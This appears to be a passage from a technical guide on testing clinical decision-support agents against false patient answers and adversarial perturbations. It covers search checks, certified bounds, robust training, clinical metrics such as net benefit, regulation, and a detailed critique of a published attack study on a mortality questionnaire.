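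If none of the patterns changes a patient's decision, then no attack within the budget can change it. This result is exact and requires neither gradients nor access to the model's internals. The same runs show which question is the most dangerous to lie about and how often a random lie would change the decision.

Exhaustive search has limits. The tester needs a true answer to every question the agent might ask after a lie. Old surveys can supply these answers, but hospital records often can't. If the agent makes random choices, the tester has to run each pattern several times. The result also applies only to the patients in the test.

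### Checking the search

When exhaustive search is too expensive, a tester can still check whether the search was a serious one. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control simulated machines, notes that how robust a defence appears can depend strongly on how people evaluate it. The following checks apply to any agent:

- Use several kinds of attack, including at least one that plans ahead.
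- Restart each search from different points and tune it again for every agent.
- Keep searching until the result stops getting worse. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 steps to 50 against their most robust game-playing agents and found no further loss of reward.
- Check that the damage grows, or at least does not shrink, as the attack budget grows. A patient who is allowed two lies can still tell only one, so a larger budget can't make the true worst case better.
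- Redesign the attack for each defence. If the developer adds software that queries contradictory answers, search for lies that agree with each other.
- Run an exhaustive search on some short consultations and count how many successful attacks the cheaper search missed.

The check on the budget has exposed weak attacks in published work. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noticed that agents sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. One agent's score in a simple game rose from 7.12 with no attack to 7.34 under the largest perturbations they tried. That difference could be chance, but they saw the same thing in several games. They concluded that PGD was a weak attack on agents, because it only tries to change the agent's action and the new action may be better. They also cite a study in which more advanced attacks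 broke all 13 published defences it examined.

Even a search that passes every check gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If the strongest attack it finds changes 12 percent of decisions, a stronger one might change many more. Nor does a failed search show that no attack would work.

### Bounds from the other side

A *certified bound* is an upper limit on the vulnerability. Software calculates, for each of the network's outputs, a range that contains every value the output could take for any permitted input. Suppose the Q-value of asking about chest pain can't fall below 0.80, and the Q-value of every other action can't rise above 0.75. Then no permitted perturbation can change the next question. If the range for another action extended to 0.85, the two ranges would overlap. The result would then be inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones and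 there may be no attack that works.

A bound on each action doesn't give a bound on the whole episode. To get one, a tester can follow every action that the calculation can't rule out, then every action that could follow each of those, and take the lowest total reward. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a shortcut that gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. It follows only one path, always taking the possible action that the agent rates lowest. In a small experiment with short episodes of a video game, the shortcut gave the same answer as the full calculation in most cases, but at some perturbation sizes it was too optimistic in 3 of 40 episodes.

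The gap between attack results and bounds can be very large. In the game RoadRunner, an agent with robust training scored 45,870 without an attack and 44,300 under PGD. However, the software could certify only 60 percent of its actions, and the shortcut gave a reward of 0. The full calculation can't give a higher figure than the shortcut, so these tests show only that the agent's true worst case is between 0 and 44,300.

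Certified bounds are often a poor choice for yes/no questions, because the calculation typically allows every value between "no" and "yes", which makes the ranges wider than necessary. Exhaustive search gives an exact answer. Bounds are more useful for laboratory results and sensor readings, which have too many possible values to try each one.

Another guarantee uses the formula from 2020 that bounds the lost reward by how much an attack can shift the agent's actions. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the formula's constant, which rises from 762 to 800 with the Shaham agent's discount factor and a largest reward of 1. The corrected formula uses the average shift over the states the agent visits instead of the largest shift. This average still has to be below 0.025 for the guarantee to be informative.

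### Robust training and its price

Developers can also use attacks to train an agent. Some methods train it on episodes that an attacker has interfered with. Others add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × robustness penalty

One possible penalty is the largest change in the agent's actions that a permitted perturbation can cause. The weight λ sets how much robustness counts compared with ordinary performance.

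Adding attacks to training can make an agent perform much worse. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a one-legged robot with ordinary training earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. When they attacked it at half of the steps during training, it earned only 174 even without an attack. Training with a penalty worked much better, giving 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 with one. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, training with attacks that are too weak doesn't make the agent meaningfully more robust.

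The 2021 study trained the agent and a learned attacker in turns. It also gave some agents a memory of earlier observations, which can help an agent cope with a false one. On a simulated running robot, the results were:

| Training | Reward without attack | Reward under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 |
| Penalty | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 |

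The penalty alone reduced clean performance by about half, while the combined method reduced it by 13 percent and was also more robust. The loss therefore depends on the method, and a developer who reports a large loss may just have used a poor one.

The method in the second 2026 paper by Andam and colleagues lets developers set how large a loss under attack they will accept, then adjusts λ during training to meet that target. Even so, the most robust of the eight methods compared in the paper was never the one that performed best without an attack.

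| Simulated robot | Best clean performance: clean / worst attack | Most robust: clean / worst attack | Clean performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 5,903 / 3,728 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 16% |
| Hopping (Hopper) | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 26% |
| Walking (Walker2d) | 6,403 / 185 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 13% |

A stricter target can lower the reward under attack. When the researchers reduced the acceptable loss from 20 to 10 percent for one method on the running robot, the method's reward under one type of attack fell from 4,680 to 888.

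These figures probably overstate the agents' robustness a little, because in both 2026 papers the researchers trained many versions of each agent and reported the one that did best against the attackers used in the final test. The 2021 study trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness, which is closer to what a hospital could expect. Choosing the agent with one set of attacks and testing it with another would be better still.

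Robust training may also protect an agent against only the kind of attack used to train it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work by Korkmaz, who found that some of the most robust game-playing agents were still vulnerable to perturbations in other directions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from games and simulated robots, though researchers have also tried robust training on agents that choose cancer doses.

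In a clinic, any loss of clean performance means more errors for honest patients. Suppose robust training lowers a questionnaire agent's accuracy on honest answers from 89 to 86 percent, and that 20 patients in every 1,000 lie. The agent would make about 29 more errors among the 980 honest patients. Even if the training prevented an error for each of the 20 who lie, total errors would still rise.

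## Measures that matter to patients and clinicians

Adding up errors in this way treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and for most clinical decisions they are not. A patient sent home during a heart attack may die, while a patient called in for an unnecessary check loses a few hours. A tester who finds an attack therefore has to report which errors it causes and how serious they are.

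### Two attacks with the same success rate

Suppose a questionnaire agent assesses 1,000 people, of whom 45 will die within four years. It flags anyone whose estimated risk is at least 10 percent, its *threshold*. These figures are invented, but the death rate and accuracy are close to those of Liu's mortality agent.

With honest answers, the agent flags 36 of the 45 people who will die (*true positives*) and 96 who will survive (*false positives*, or false alarms). It misses the other 9 deaths and correctly leaves 859 survivors unflagged (*true negatives*), so 895 of its decisions are correct.

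A missed-case attack turns 18 true positives into misses, and a false-alarm attack turns 18 true negatives into false alarms. Each changes 18 of the 895 correct decisions, so both have a success rate of 2.0 percent.

| | No attack | Missed-case attack | False-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| Missed cases | 9 | 27 | 9 |
| False alarms | 96 | 96 | 114 |
| True negatives | 859 | 859 | 841 |
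| Accuracy | 89.5% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | 89.9% | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| Net benefit (explained below) | 0.0253 | 0.0073 | 0.0233 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people needing action whom the agent flags, and *specificity* is the share of people not needing action whom it does not flag. To measure them under attack, the tester compares the agent's decisions on the false answers with the patients' true conditions. The tester has to use the clinic's threshold, because the clinic will not change it each time someone gives false answers.

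Accuracy is the same under both attacks, although one of them halves the number of deaths the agent catches. Accuracy is a poor measure here even without an attack, because an agent that flagged nobody would catch no deaths but would still be right 95.5 percent of the time, more often than this agent.

The AUC can also barely change despite the damage. It compares every person who died with every person who survived, which here makes 45 × 955 = 42,975 pairs. Suppose the 18 people scored just above the threshold, and the attack lowers each score to just below it, falling below the scores of 10 survivors. That reverses 180 pairs and lowers the AUC by about 0.004, while sensitivity falls from 80 to 40 percent. An intruder who lowered everyone's score by the same amount could stop the agent flagging anyone without changing the AUC.

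When a condition is rare, even sensitivity and specificity should be reported with counts. In this example, a change of one percentage point in specificity changes the result for about ten people, while the same change in sensitivity corresponds to less than half a person.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 2 percent of the people given a 2 percent risk of death will die. Suppose 100 people are given that risk, and 2 of them die. Ten more people conceal their symptoms and are also given a 2 percent risk, though truthful answers would have put them at 20 percent. Two of those ten die. The group now has 4 deaths among 110 people, or 3.6 percent, so the prediction understates the group's risk by almost half.

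A 10 percent threshold makes sense only if the scores match actual risks. The Shaham agent's guesser trained on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, so its scores are far too high. If the balance was exact and the scores were otherwise accurate, multiplying the odds by 45/955 would correct them. A 10 percent risk would then correspond to a score of about 0.70, and a threshold of 0.10 on the raw scores would flag people with a risk as low as about half a percent.

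### Net benefit

*Net benefit* combines both kinds of error at a chosen threshold. Vickers and Elkin proposed it in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p is the threshold. The weight p/(1 − p) follows from the choice of threshold. A clinic that acts only when the risk is at least 10 percent must regard acting and waiting as equally good at exactly 10 percent. Of ten patients at that risk, one needs the action and nine receive it unnecessarily. The benefit to that one patient must therefore equal the combined harm to the other nine, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

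Without an attack, the net benefit is 36/1,000 − (96/1,000 × 1/9) = 0.0253. That is as good as finding about 25 of the deaths with no false alarms. The missed-case attack lowers the net benefit by 71 percent, to 0.0073, and the false-alarm attack by 8 percent, to 0.0233.

The choice of threshold is a value judgement. Choosing 10 percent means deciding that one death caught is worth nine false alarms, and patients, doctors and hospital managers may disagree about that. A developer could also pick whichever threshold makes the agent look best. To address both problems, testers usually report net benefit over a range of thresholds, which they should fix before seeing any results.

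| Threshold | False alarms worth one true positive | No attack | Missed-case attack | False-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.0309 | 0.0129 | 0.0300 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.0253 | 0.0073 | 0.0233 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.0120 | −0.0060 | 0.0075 |

In the table, the agent's decisions stay fixed and only the weight changes. If changing the threshold would also change which patients the clinic flags, the tester has to recount the true and false positives at each threshold.

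The missed-case attack does more damage at every threshold below 0.5, so people with different values can agree on which attack to address first. They may still disagree about whether to use the agent. At a threshold of 0.20, the missed-case attack makes the agent worse than flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of 0.

Ranking agents by accuracy also involves a value judgement, because it gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit at a threshold of 0.5, where a false alarm counts as much as a missed death. Few doctors would choose that threshold for a fatal disease.

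### How severe, how late, and for whom

Net benefit treats every missed case alike. A severity-weighted measure counts the additional errors of each type that the attack causes, multiplies each count by a weight, and divides the total by the number of patients:

added harm = (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …) / n

Here k is the number of added errors of one type, and w is how bad one such error is. The weights can change which agent looks safer. In the triage example, a false first answer changes 30 decisions by the triage agent and 80 by the checklist. Both agents miss the ten patients in group B. The triage agent also misses the ten in group C, while the checklist raises 60 more false alarms than the triage agent. Although the checklist changes more decisions, it does less harm if missing one group C patient is worse than six false alarms.

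The weights are open to the same objection as the threshold. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) makes a similar point about the reward weights used to train medical agents, which embed judgements about severity and trade-offs. Zhao wants researchers to treat the effect of changing those weights as a main result. If a small change produces a very different policy, they have found a problem with their objective, not the best agent.

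Clinicians can avoid some of this by listing dangerous decisions in advance. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician, an agent that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions and used intensive-care records to count how often doctors had made each one.

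| Hazardous decision | Times the hazard could arise | Times doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

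A tester can count the same hazards as Festor and colleagues, both with and without an attack. They did not study attacks, but their figures supply a baseline. Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the original agent would have made 20,079. An attack that added 1,410 hazardous decisions would therefore cancel the agent's advantage on this measure. Retraining the agent with a penalty for each hazard reduced its total to 18,929.

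Such a list still needs judgement. There is no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The researchers also gave all four hazards the same penalty, which they set by trial and error. Zhao warns that an agent can accept even a large penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere, so decisions that are never acceptable need a hard limit.

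Besides the added questions and tests, the tester should report how much later the patient gets the right action. Pather and colleagues had a doctor estimate waiting times at a South African hospital. By those estimates, a patient wrongly moved from the second most urgent category to the non-urgent one could wait 12 hours longer. Some patients in a test never get the right action, so they have no delay to measure. The tester should count them separately, because leaving them out of the average would hide the worst failures.

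An average can also hide harm to one group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that acceptable results in some groups may mask worse results in others. Suppose that 30 of the 45 deaths are among older people and 15 among younger ones, and that the agent catches 80 percent in each group. If 10 of the 18 deaths that the attack makes the agent miss are among younger people, sensitivity falls to 40 percent overall, but to 53 percent for the older group and 13 percent for the younger one.

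The tester should name the worst-affected group, but estimates from small groups are unreliable. Catching two of 15 deaths is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 4 to 38 percent. If a tester splits 45 deaths into nine groups of five, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one group will show a sensitivity of 40 percent or less, even if the true figure is 80 percent in all nine. The FDA's draft recommends planning group comparisons in advance, for factors including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinic and equipment. It also recommends including enough patients for a statistically sound result whenever a developer makes a claim about a particular group.

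### When the agent defers

An agent that is unsure can pass the patient to a clinician or ask the patient to confirm an answer. Zhao argues that the agent's uncertainty should determine which it does, and that an agent that abstains at the right times can be worth more than one that always gives advice.

Deferral can also make a test result look better than it is. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 attacks, defers 600 times and makes 400 decisions, 40 of them wrong because of the attacks. The attack success rate is 10 percent of decisions but 4 percent of attempts. If the agent deferred every time, the rate would be 0 percent of attempts, but clinicians would have to make every decision. The tester should therefore report how many decisions were right, wrong and deferred, both with and without attacks.

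Extra deferrals are a burden in themselves. In the English practice that could receive 300 requests in a day, a rise in the deferral rate from 5 to 15 percent would send another 30 patients to the triage doctor. Some attackers may want to be deferred. A patient who cannot get an "urgent" decision from the agent might still see a doctor sooner by giving answers that confuse it.

Tests of confirmation requests similarly need to compare how often the agent queries false answers with how often it queries true ones. An agent that queries every answer will include all the false ones, but honest patients will soon stop reading its questions.

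### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Many of these systems advise a clinician, who may accept, change, delay or ignore the recommendation. What happens to the patient depends on both the clinician and the agent, so Zhao treats them as a joint policy. A wrong recommendation does no harm if the clinician rejects it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

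Two experiments suggest that clinicians reject far fewer wrong suggestions than a developer might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, they rated 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
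|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The groups were small and the images may have differed in difficulty, so the gap between the two columns is only a rough measure of the effect of bad advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger randomised experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When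 clinicians also saw images showing what the biased model had relied on, accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead, but this difference could be due to chance.

In both experiments, the clinicians had accurate evidence and only the advice was wrong. A clinician who reads a dishonest patient's answers has the same false evidence as the agent, which makes the error harder to catch. A clinician who examines the patient may be more likely to catch it.

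How a clinic uses the agent can matter more than how alert its staff are. A doctor who sees only the patients the agent flags would miss all 18 patients hidden by the missed-case attack, however careful the doctor was, but could correct all 18 errors caused by the false-alarm attack.

A good test would show clinicians the same cases with normal advice, attacked advice or no advice, assigned at random. The tester would report how often clinicians followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. An override rate alone doesn't show whether the rejected advice was right or wrong. A clinician who rejected one recommendation in ten at random would reject a tenth of the wrong advice, but also a tenth of the right advice. Zhao also recommends recording how the system displays its advice, how quickly clinicians respond, and whether the recommendations change what they write in the record,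 since later agents may learn from that record.

### Why attack success is not a probability of harm

An attack success rate measures how often attempted attacks work. To estimate the risk to patients, the tester would also need to know how often people attempt attacks, how often clinicians follow the wrong advice, and how often that injures someone. Suppose an attack works half the time, clinicians follow 60 percent of the wrong advice, and 20 percent of the patients affected come to harm. The chance of harm per attempt is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 percent. Nobody knows whether the share of patients who attempt the attack is closer to one in 100, which would lead to 600 cases of harm per million patients, or one in 10,000, which would lead to 6.

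Medical device makers normally estimate safety risks from the likelihood and severity of harm. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends a separate assessment for security risks, because past data and models cannot give the likelihood of a security incident. This assessment is based on *exploitability*, which is how readily someone could take advantage of a weakness. Before a device goes on sale, its maker can assume the worst case and add suitable protections, or justify a less pessimistic assessment. The maker also explains how it scores the risks, what level it will accept, and how it passes security risks into the safety assessment.

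For a questionnaire agent, exploitability depends partly on how many false answers an attack needs, whether patients could find those answers without access to the model, and how many attempts they get. Exploitability can also change, and the FDA notes that if a hired tester can exploit a weakness, attackers will probably become more able to do so over the life of the device.

False answers from patients concern both the safety assessment and the security assessment. Researchers can measure how often patients make honest mistakes, so these belong in the ordinary safety assessment. Researchers could also estimate how often patients lie today, but that rate may rise once patients learn which answers get them seen sooner. A past rate of lying is therefore a starting point for the safety assessment, but it can't replace the security assessment.

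### What regulators require

None of the US or EU rules described here sets a maximum attack success rate or any other numerical threshold for robustness.

The current version of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, recommends a threat model covering the whole system around a device, including hospital networks, and a risk assessment based on that model. The guidance is not binding, but a US law in effect since March 2023 requires makers of most internet-capable devices with software to submit cybersecurity information when they seek permission to sell them. Both apply only to medical devices, and some decision-support software does not legally count as one.

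The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more relevant to adversarial testing. It recommends checking how well a model performs when its inputs change in reasonably foreseeable ways, and setting clinically justified criteria for success before a study begins. Where a person makes the final decision, it recommends considering tests of the person and the device together. For software that predicts outcomes, it suggests calibration analysis among other methods. According to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the cybersecurity section lists data poisoning and model evasion among the risks that makers should address. *Model evasion* means altering inputs to cause a wrong output, as a false answer does.

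The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, the technology behind conversational agents. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The cybersecurity paragraph concerns "unauthorised third parties", which arguably excludes a patient answering questions about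 their own health. But Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies from interaction with people, which could cover false answers whatever the motive.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The technical standards that might define "appropriate" more exactly were still in development.

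Some triage agents could face an earlier date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for emergency patient triage. The rules for medical devices may also change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal that would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for these products.

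### A reporting table

Because there is no official threshold, developers have to set and defend their own limits. The table lists what a reader needs to judge the result. The last two stages in its final row follow the "evidence card" that Zhao proposes for medical reinforcement learning.

| Item | What to report | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker's aim and knowledge, permitted false answers, attack budget, number of tries | "Robust to attack", with no attacker specified |
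| Patients | Number tested, number who truly needed action, source of the data | Percentages without counts |
| Search | Types of attack, number of runs, whether the search was exhaustive | One weak attack |
| Attack success | Missed cases and false alarms separately, as a share of all patients and of decisions that were correct before | One combined rate |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Values at the threshold in use, with honest answers, random mistakes and attacks | Accuracy or AUC alone |
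| Calibration | Predicted and actual risk, with and without the attack | Raw scores presented as risks |
| Net benefit | Value at the threshold in use and across a range fixed in advance | A threshold chosen after seeing the results |
| Severity | Hazards or weights, who chose them, and results with other weights | Treating all errors as equal |
| Delay and burden | Added questions, tests and waiting time; number of patients who never got the right action | Averages that leave those patients out |
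| Patient groups | Results for groups chosen in advance, with the worst group and the uncertainty | An overall average |
| Deferral | Right, wrong and deferred decisions; confirmations requested for true and false answers | Success rates that leave out deferrals |
| Clinicians | How often they follow wrong advice and reject right advice; which patients they never see | "A doctor makes the final decision" |
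| Likelihood | How easily someone could carry out the attack; any evidence of how often people try | Attack success presented as the risk to patients |
| Stage of evidence | Old records, live use with the advice hidden from staff, assisted use, randomised trial or monitored routine use | A simulation presented as clinical proof |

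## Checking a published result: attacks on a mortality questionnaire

Liu's 2025 study of the mortality questionnaire reports that attacks changed between a third and two-thirds of the agent's correct predictions, even though the false records had to satisfy medical rules. The paper describes its methods in enough detail to check whether this means that a patient who lies has at least a one-in-three chance of getting a wrong prediction.

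### The experiment

Liu built a copy of the Shaham agent using 182,630 survey records collected between 2005 and 2011. About 4.5 percent of the people died within four years. Liu trained the copy on the 122,019 records up to 2009 and tested it on the 60,611 from 2010 and 2011. Splitting the data by year is more realistic than Shaham and colleagues' random split, because a clinic will use an agent on people it sees after the training data was collected. The copy chose from the same 50 items and could ask at most eight questions. Its AUC of 0.86 is close to the original's 0.865.

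It is not an exact copy. The network Liu describes has no output for "guess", the action that ends a consultation, so it is unclear how consultations ended after an average of 4.2 questions.

The study tested six white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD. Of the other four, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps, DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack (C&W) look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. Each attack ran with seven values of ε, from 0.1 to 2.0, on 1,000 people whose outcome the agent had predicted correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the final prediction.

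| Attack | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.06% | 18.36% | 57.35% |
| BIM | 40.16% | 21.84% | 66.64% |
| PGD | 44.63% | 23.20% | 71.76% |
| DeepFool | 48.80% | 27.90% | 79.10% |
| C&W | 53.89% | 27.76% | 85.16% |
| AutoAttack | 64.70% | 36.52% | 91.09% |

### One average for seven different attackers

Each average covers all seven values of ε, and each value describes a different attacker, so the average depends on which values the researcher included. An L∞ attacker can already give any answer at an ε of 2.0, so AutoAttack's success at an ε of 3.0 should also be 91.09 percent. Including that eighth value would raise its average from 64.70 to 68.0 percent.

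Liu defends an ε of 2.0 as medically plausible with examples such as a 45-year-old who appears to be 55. That ten-year difference is a change of only 0.3 on the same scale, while an ε of 2.0 can turn an 18-year-old into an 85-year-old.

Success rose with ε, so AutoAttack's 36.52 percent was at the smallest ε, 0.1, which is too small to change a yes/no answer. Either many predictions depend on small differences in a few numerical items, such as 1.5 points of body mass index, or the attack used values that no patient can give. Liu does not report which items changed.

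### Mostly false alarms

The copy was right about 89 percent of people before any attack, but predicting that everyone will survive would be right about 95.5 percent of the time. The agent may still be useful. Its balanced training makes it predict death too often, which lowers accuracy but helps it find more of the people who will die. Liu doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell how many deaths the agent found.

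Deaths can make up at most about 5 percent of the correctly classified cases, so the 1,000 people in the attack test probably included no more than about 51 who died.

At its lowest success rate, AutoAttack changed about 365 of the 1,000 predictions. At most 51 of those could be missed deaths, so at least 314, or 86 percent, must be false alarms. The attack might also have caused no missed deaths, even at its highest success rate, because the roughly 89 predictions it failed to change could include all 51 deaths. Every success rate in the table is therefore compatible with any number of missed deaths from 0 to 51.

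The figures therefore say almost nothing about a sick patient who wants to appear healthy.

### Whether the agent could change its questions

A test of Liu's claim about early errors has to let the agent choose its questions again after each false answer. The printed FGSM procedure takes the answers and a record of which questions the agent has asked, calculates a gradient for the answers, changes them and returns the result. It leaves the record unchanged and doesn't run the agent again, so the agent can't choose different questions. The paper doesn't describe a rerun for the other attacks either.

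As described, these attacks alter a finished record. They test the guesser, which is an ordinary classifier, but not the agent that learned by reinforcement learning which questions to ask. The results could understate the attacks' success, because a false answer may lead the agent to skip a revealing question, or overstate it, because a later question may offset the false answer's effect.

It is also unclear how many answers the attacks changed. The agent asked 4.2 questions on average, so with age, sex and race it would have collected about seven of the 50 items. Liu writes that FGSM maintained "the masked structure", which could mean that it didn't change the unasked items or only that it didn't change the marks.

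The reported size of the changes fits neither reading. FGSM moves every item it is free to change by exactly ε, so changing k items moves the record by a straight-line distance of ε × √k. With the average ε of 0.89, the average distance would be about 2.3 for seven items and 6.3 for all 50. The reported average is 0.905, which corresponds to one item. Answers already at the end of the scale may have been unable to move, and the medical rules may have reversed other changes, but together these would have had to cancel most of the attack. If only one item really changed, the success rates would be more worrying. The study may also have measured distance differently.

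An attack that alters only one item might still alter something a patient could not lie about. In the logs printed by Shaham and colleagues, the agent made its predictions for a 27-year-old and an 83-year-old without asking them any questions. Neither could have changed the prediction by lying in an answer, but an attack on the record could still change their recorded ages. One of Liu's examples of a large change turns a 20-year-old into a 60-year-old.

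### How strong the attacks were

The printed FGSM formula appears to have the wrong sign. The attack's target is the opposite of the correct prediction, and its loss is −log(probability of the target). Making the target more likely means lowering the loss, so the formula should subtract the gradient step, but the printed version adds it. If the guesser gives the target a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.20. A step that raises the loss to 1.61 lowers the probability to 0.20, which makes the guesser more confident in the correct answer. The printed PGD formula has the same problem.

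A program that followed these formulas would probably have failed on most people. Liu ran the attacks mainly with two standard software packages, ART and Foolbox, so the mistake may be only in the write-up. The paper does not link to any code that could be used to check this.

The name "AutoAttack" is also misleading here. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a fixed set of four attacks: two improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that looks for small changes, and one that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 image classifiers that other researchers had designed to be robust, and nearly all did worse than reported. Liu's text describes these four attacks, but the table of settings lists a combination of FGSM, PGD and C&W.

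The standard set of attacks could not have run on this agent without changes. One of them, an improved version of PGD, divides by the gap between the classifier's highest output and a combination of its third and fourth highest, so it needs at least four outputs. The guesser has only two, death and survival.

A combination of attacks that counts a case as broken whenever any of its members breaks it can't do worse than its best member, so AutoAttack's first place is not very informative. This is still the right way to count, and Goodfellow (2018) recommends it in *New CleverHans Feature* because taking the single best attack can greatly understate the worst case. For example, if three attacks each break 20 of 100 cases with no overlap, each succeeds in 20 percent of cases, but an attacker who can choose among them succeeds in 60 percent.

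Other signs suggest that the search was too weak. Liu ran BIM and PGD for 40 steps of ε/40, so an item could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. An item that moved the wrong way for ten steps could get only halfway to the limit. Croce and Hein compared ordinary versions of PGD using steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and a version with steps of ε/4 did best most often.

The results pass two of the checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, because success rises with ε and the repeated attacks beat the single-step one. But the guide also recommends raising ε until attacks reach 100 percent success. FGSM reached only 57.35 percent and AutoAttack 91.09 percent, although the largest ε allowed almost any false record. The medical rules may have blocked some attacks, but a better search would probably have found more that succeeded.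 Weak searches therefore lower the study's success rates, while impossible answers inflate them.

### What the 97.6 percent counts

According to the abstract, the study had a 97.6 percent success rate in generating clinically plausible false records. This is the share of settings (41 of 42) in which the records passed a first check of physiological limits. Each setting is one attack at one value of ε. Liu does not say how many records in a setting had to pass for the setting to count as a success.

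Other checks gave lower figures, with only 35 settings preserving the expected correlations between items. Automatic repairs raised the number that met all the rules to 40, and the last two needed manual correction. Correlation is also a strange way to test whether one patient's record is plausible, because it describes a group of people and a single record can't violate it.

Some of the 247 rules can't have been applied to the data. The printed examples include limits on blood pressure and a rule that people with diabetes should have raised glucose, but neither blood pressure nor glucose is among the 50 items. Even so, in one example of a repaired record, a patient's glucose was changed from 80 to 140.

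In another example, a 25-year-old has a body mass index of 35, and the false record gives it as 18. The rule rejects this as sudden weight loss. But the agent would receive only the false value, which is believable for a 25-year-old, so the software would already need the true value to detect the change.

### What the significance tests compare

Liu reports a significant difference between the attacks (p = 0.0001). The test uses 105 results, apparently because most attacks ran in two or three software packages at each value of ε. It treats these results as independent repeats of the same experiment, but much of the variation among them comes from the values of ε that the researcher chose. Adding more values would increase the number of results without testing any more people.

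A better comparison would run both attacks on the same people at the same ε and count the people on whom only one attack succeeded. The paper's margin of error for a single success rate, about 3 percentage points either way, is right for 1,000 people.

The comparison of software packages has a similar flaw, because the strongest attack, AutoAttack, ran only in ART. Attacks succeeded 48.5 percent of the time in ART and 43.8 percent in Foolbox, which Liu presents as evidence that ART is more effective. Without AutoAttack, ART's average falls to 45.3 percent, and its lead shrinks from 4.7 percentage points to 1.5.

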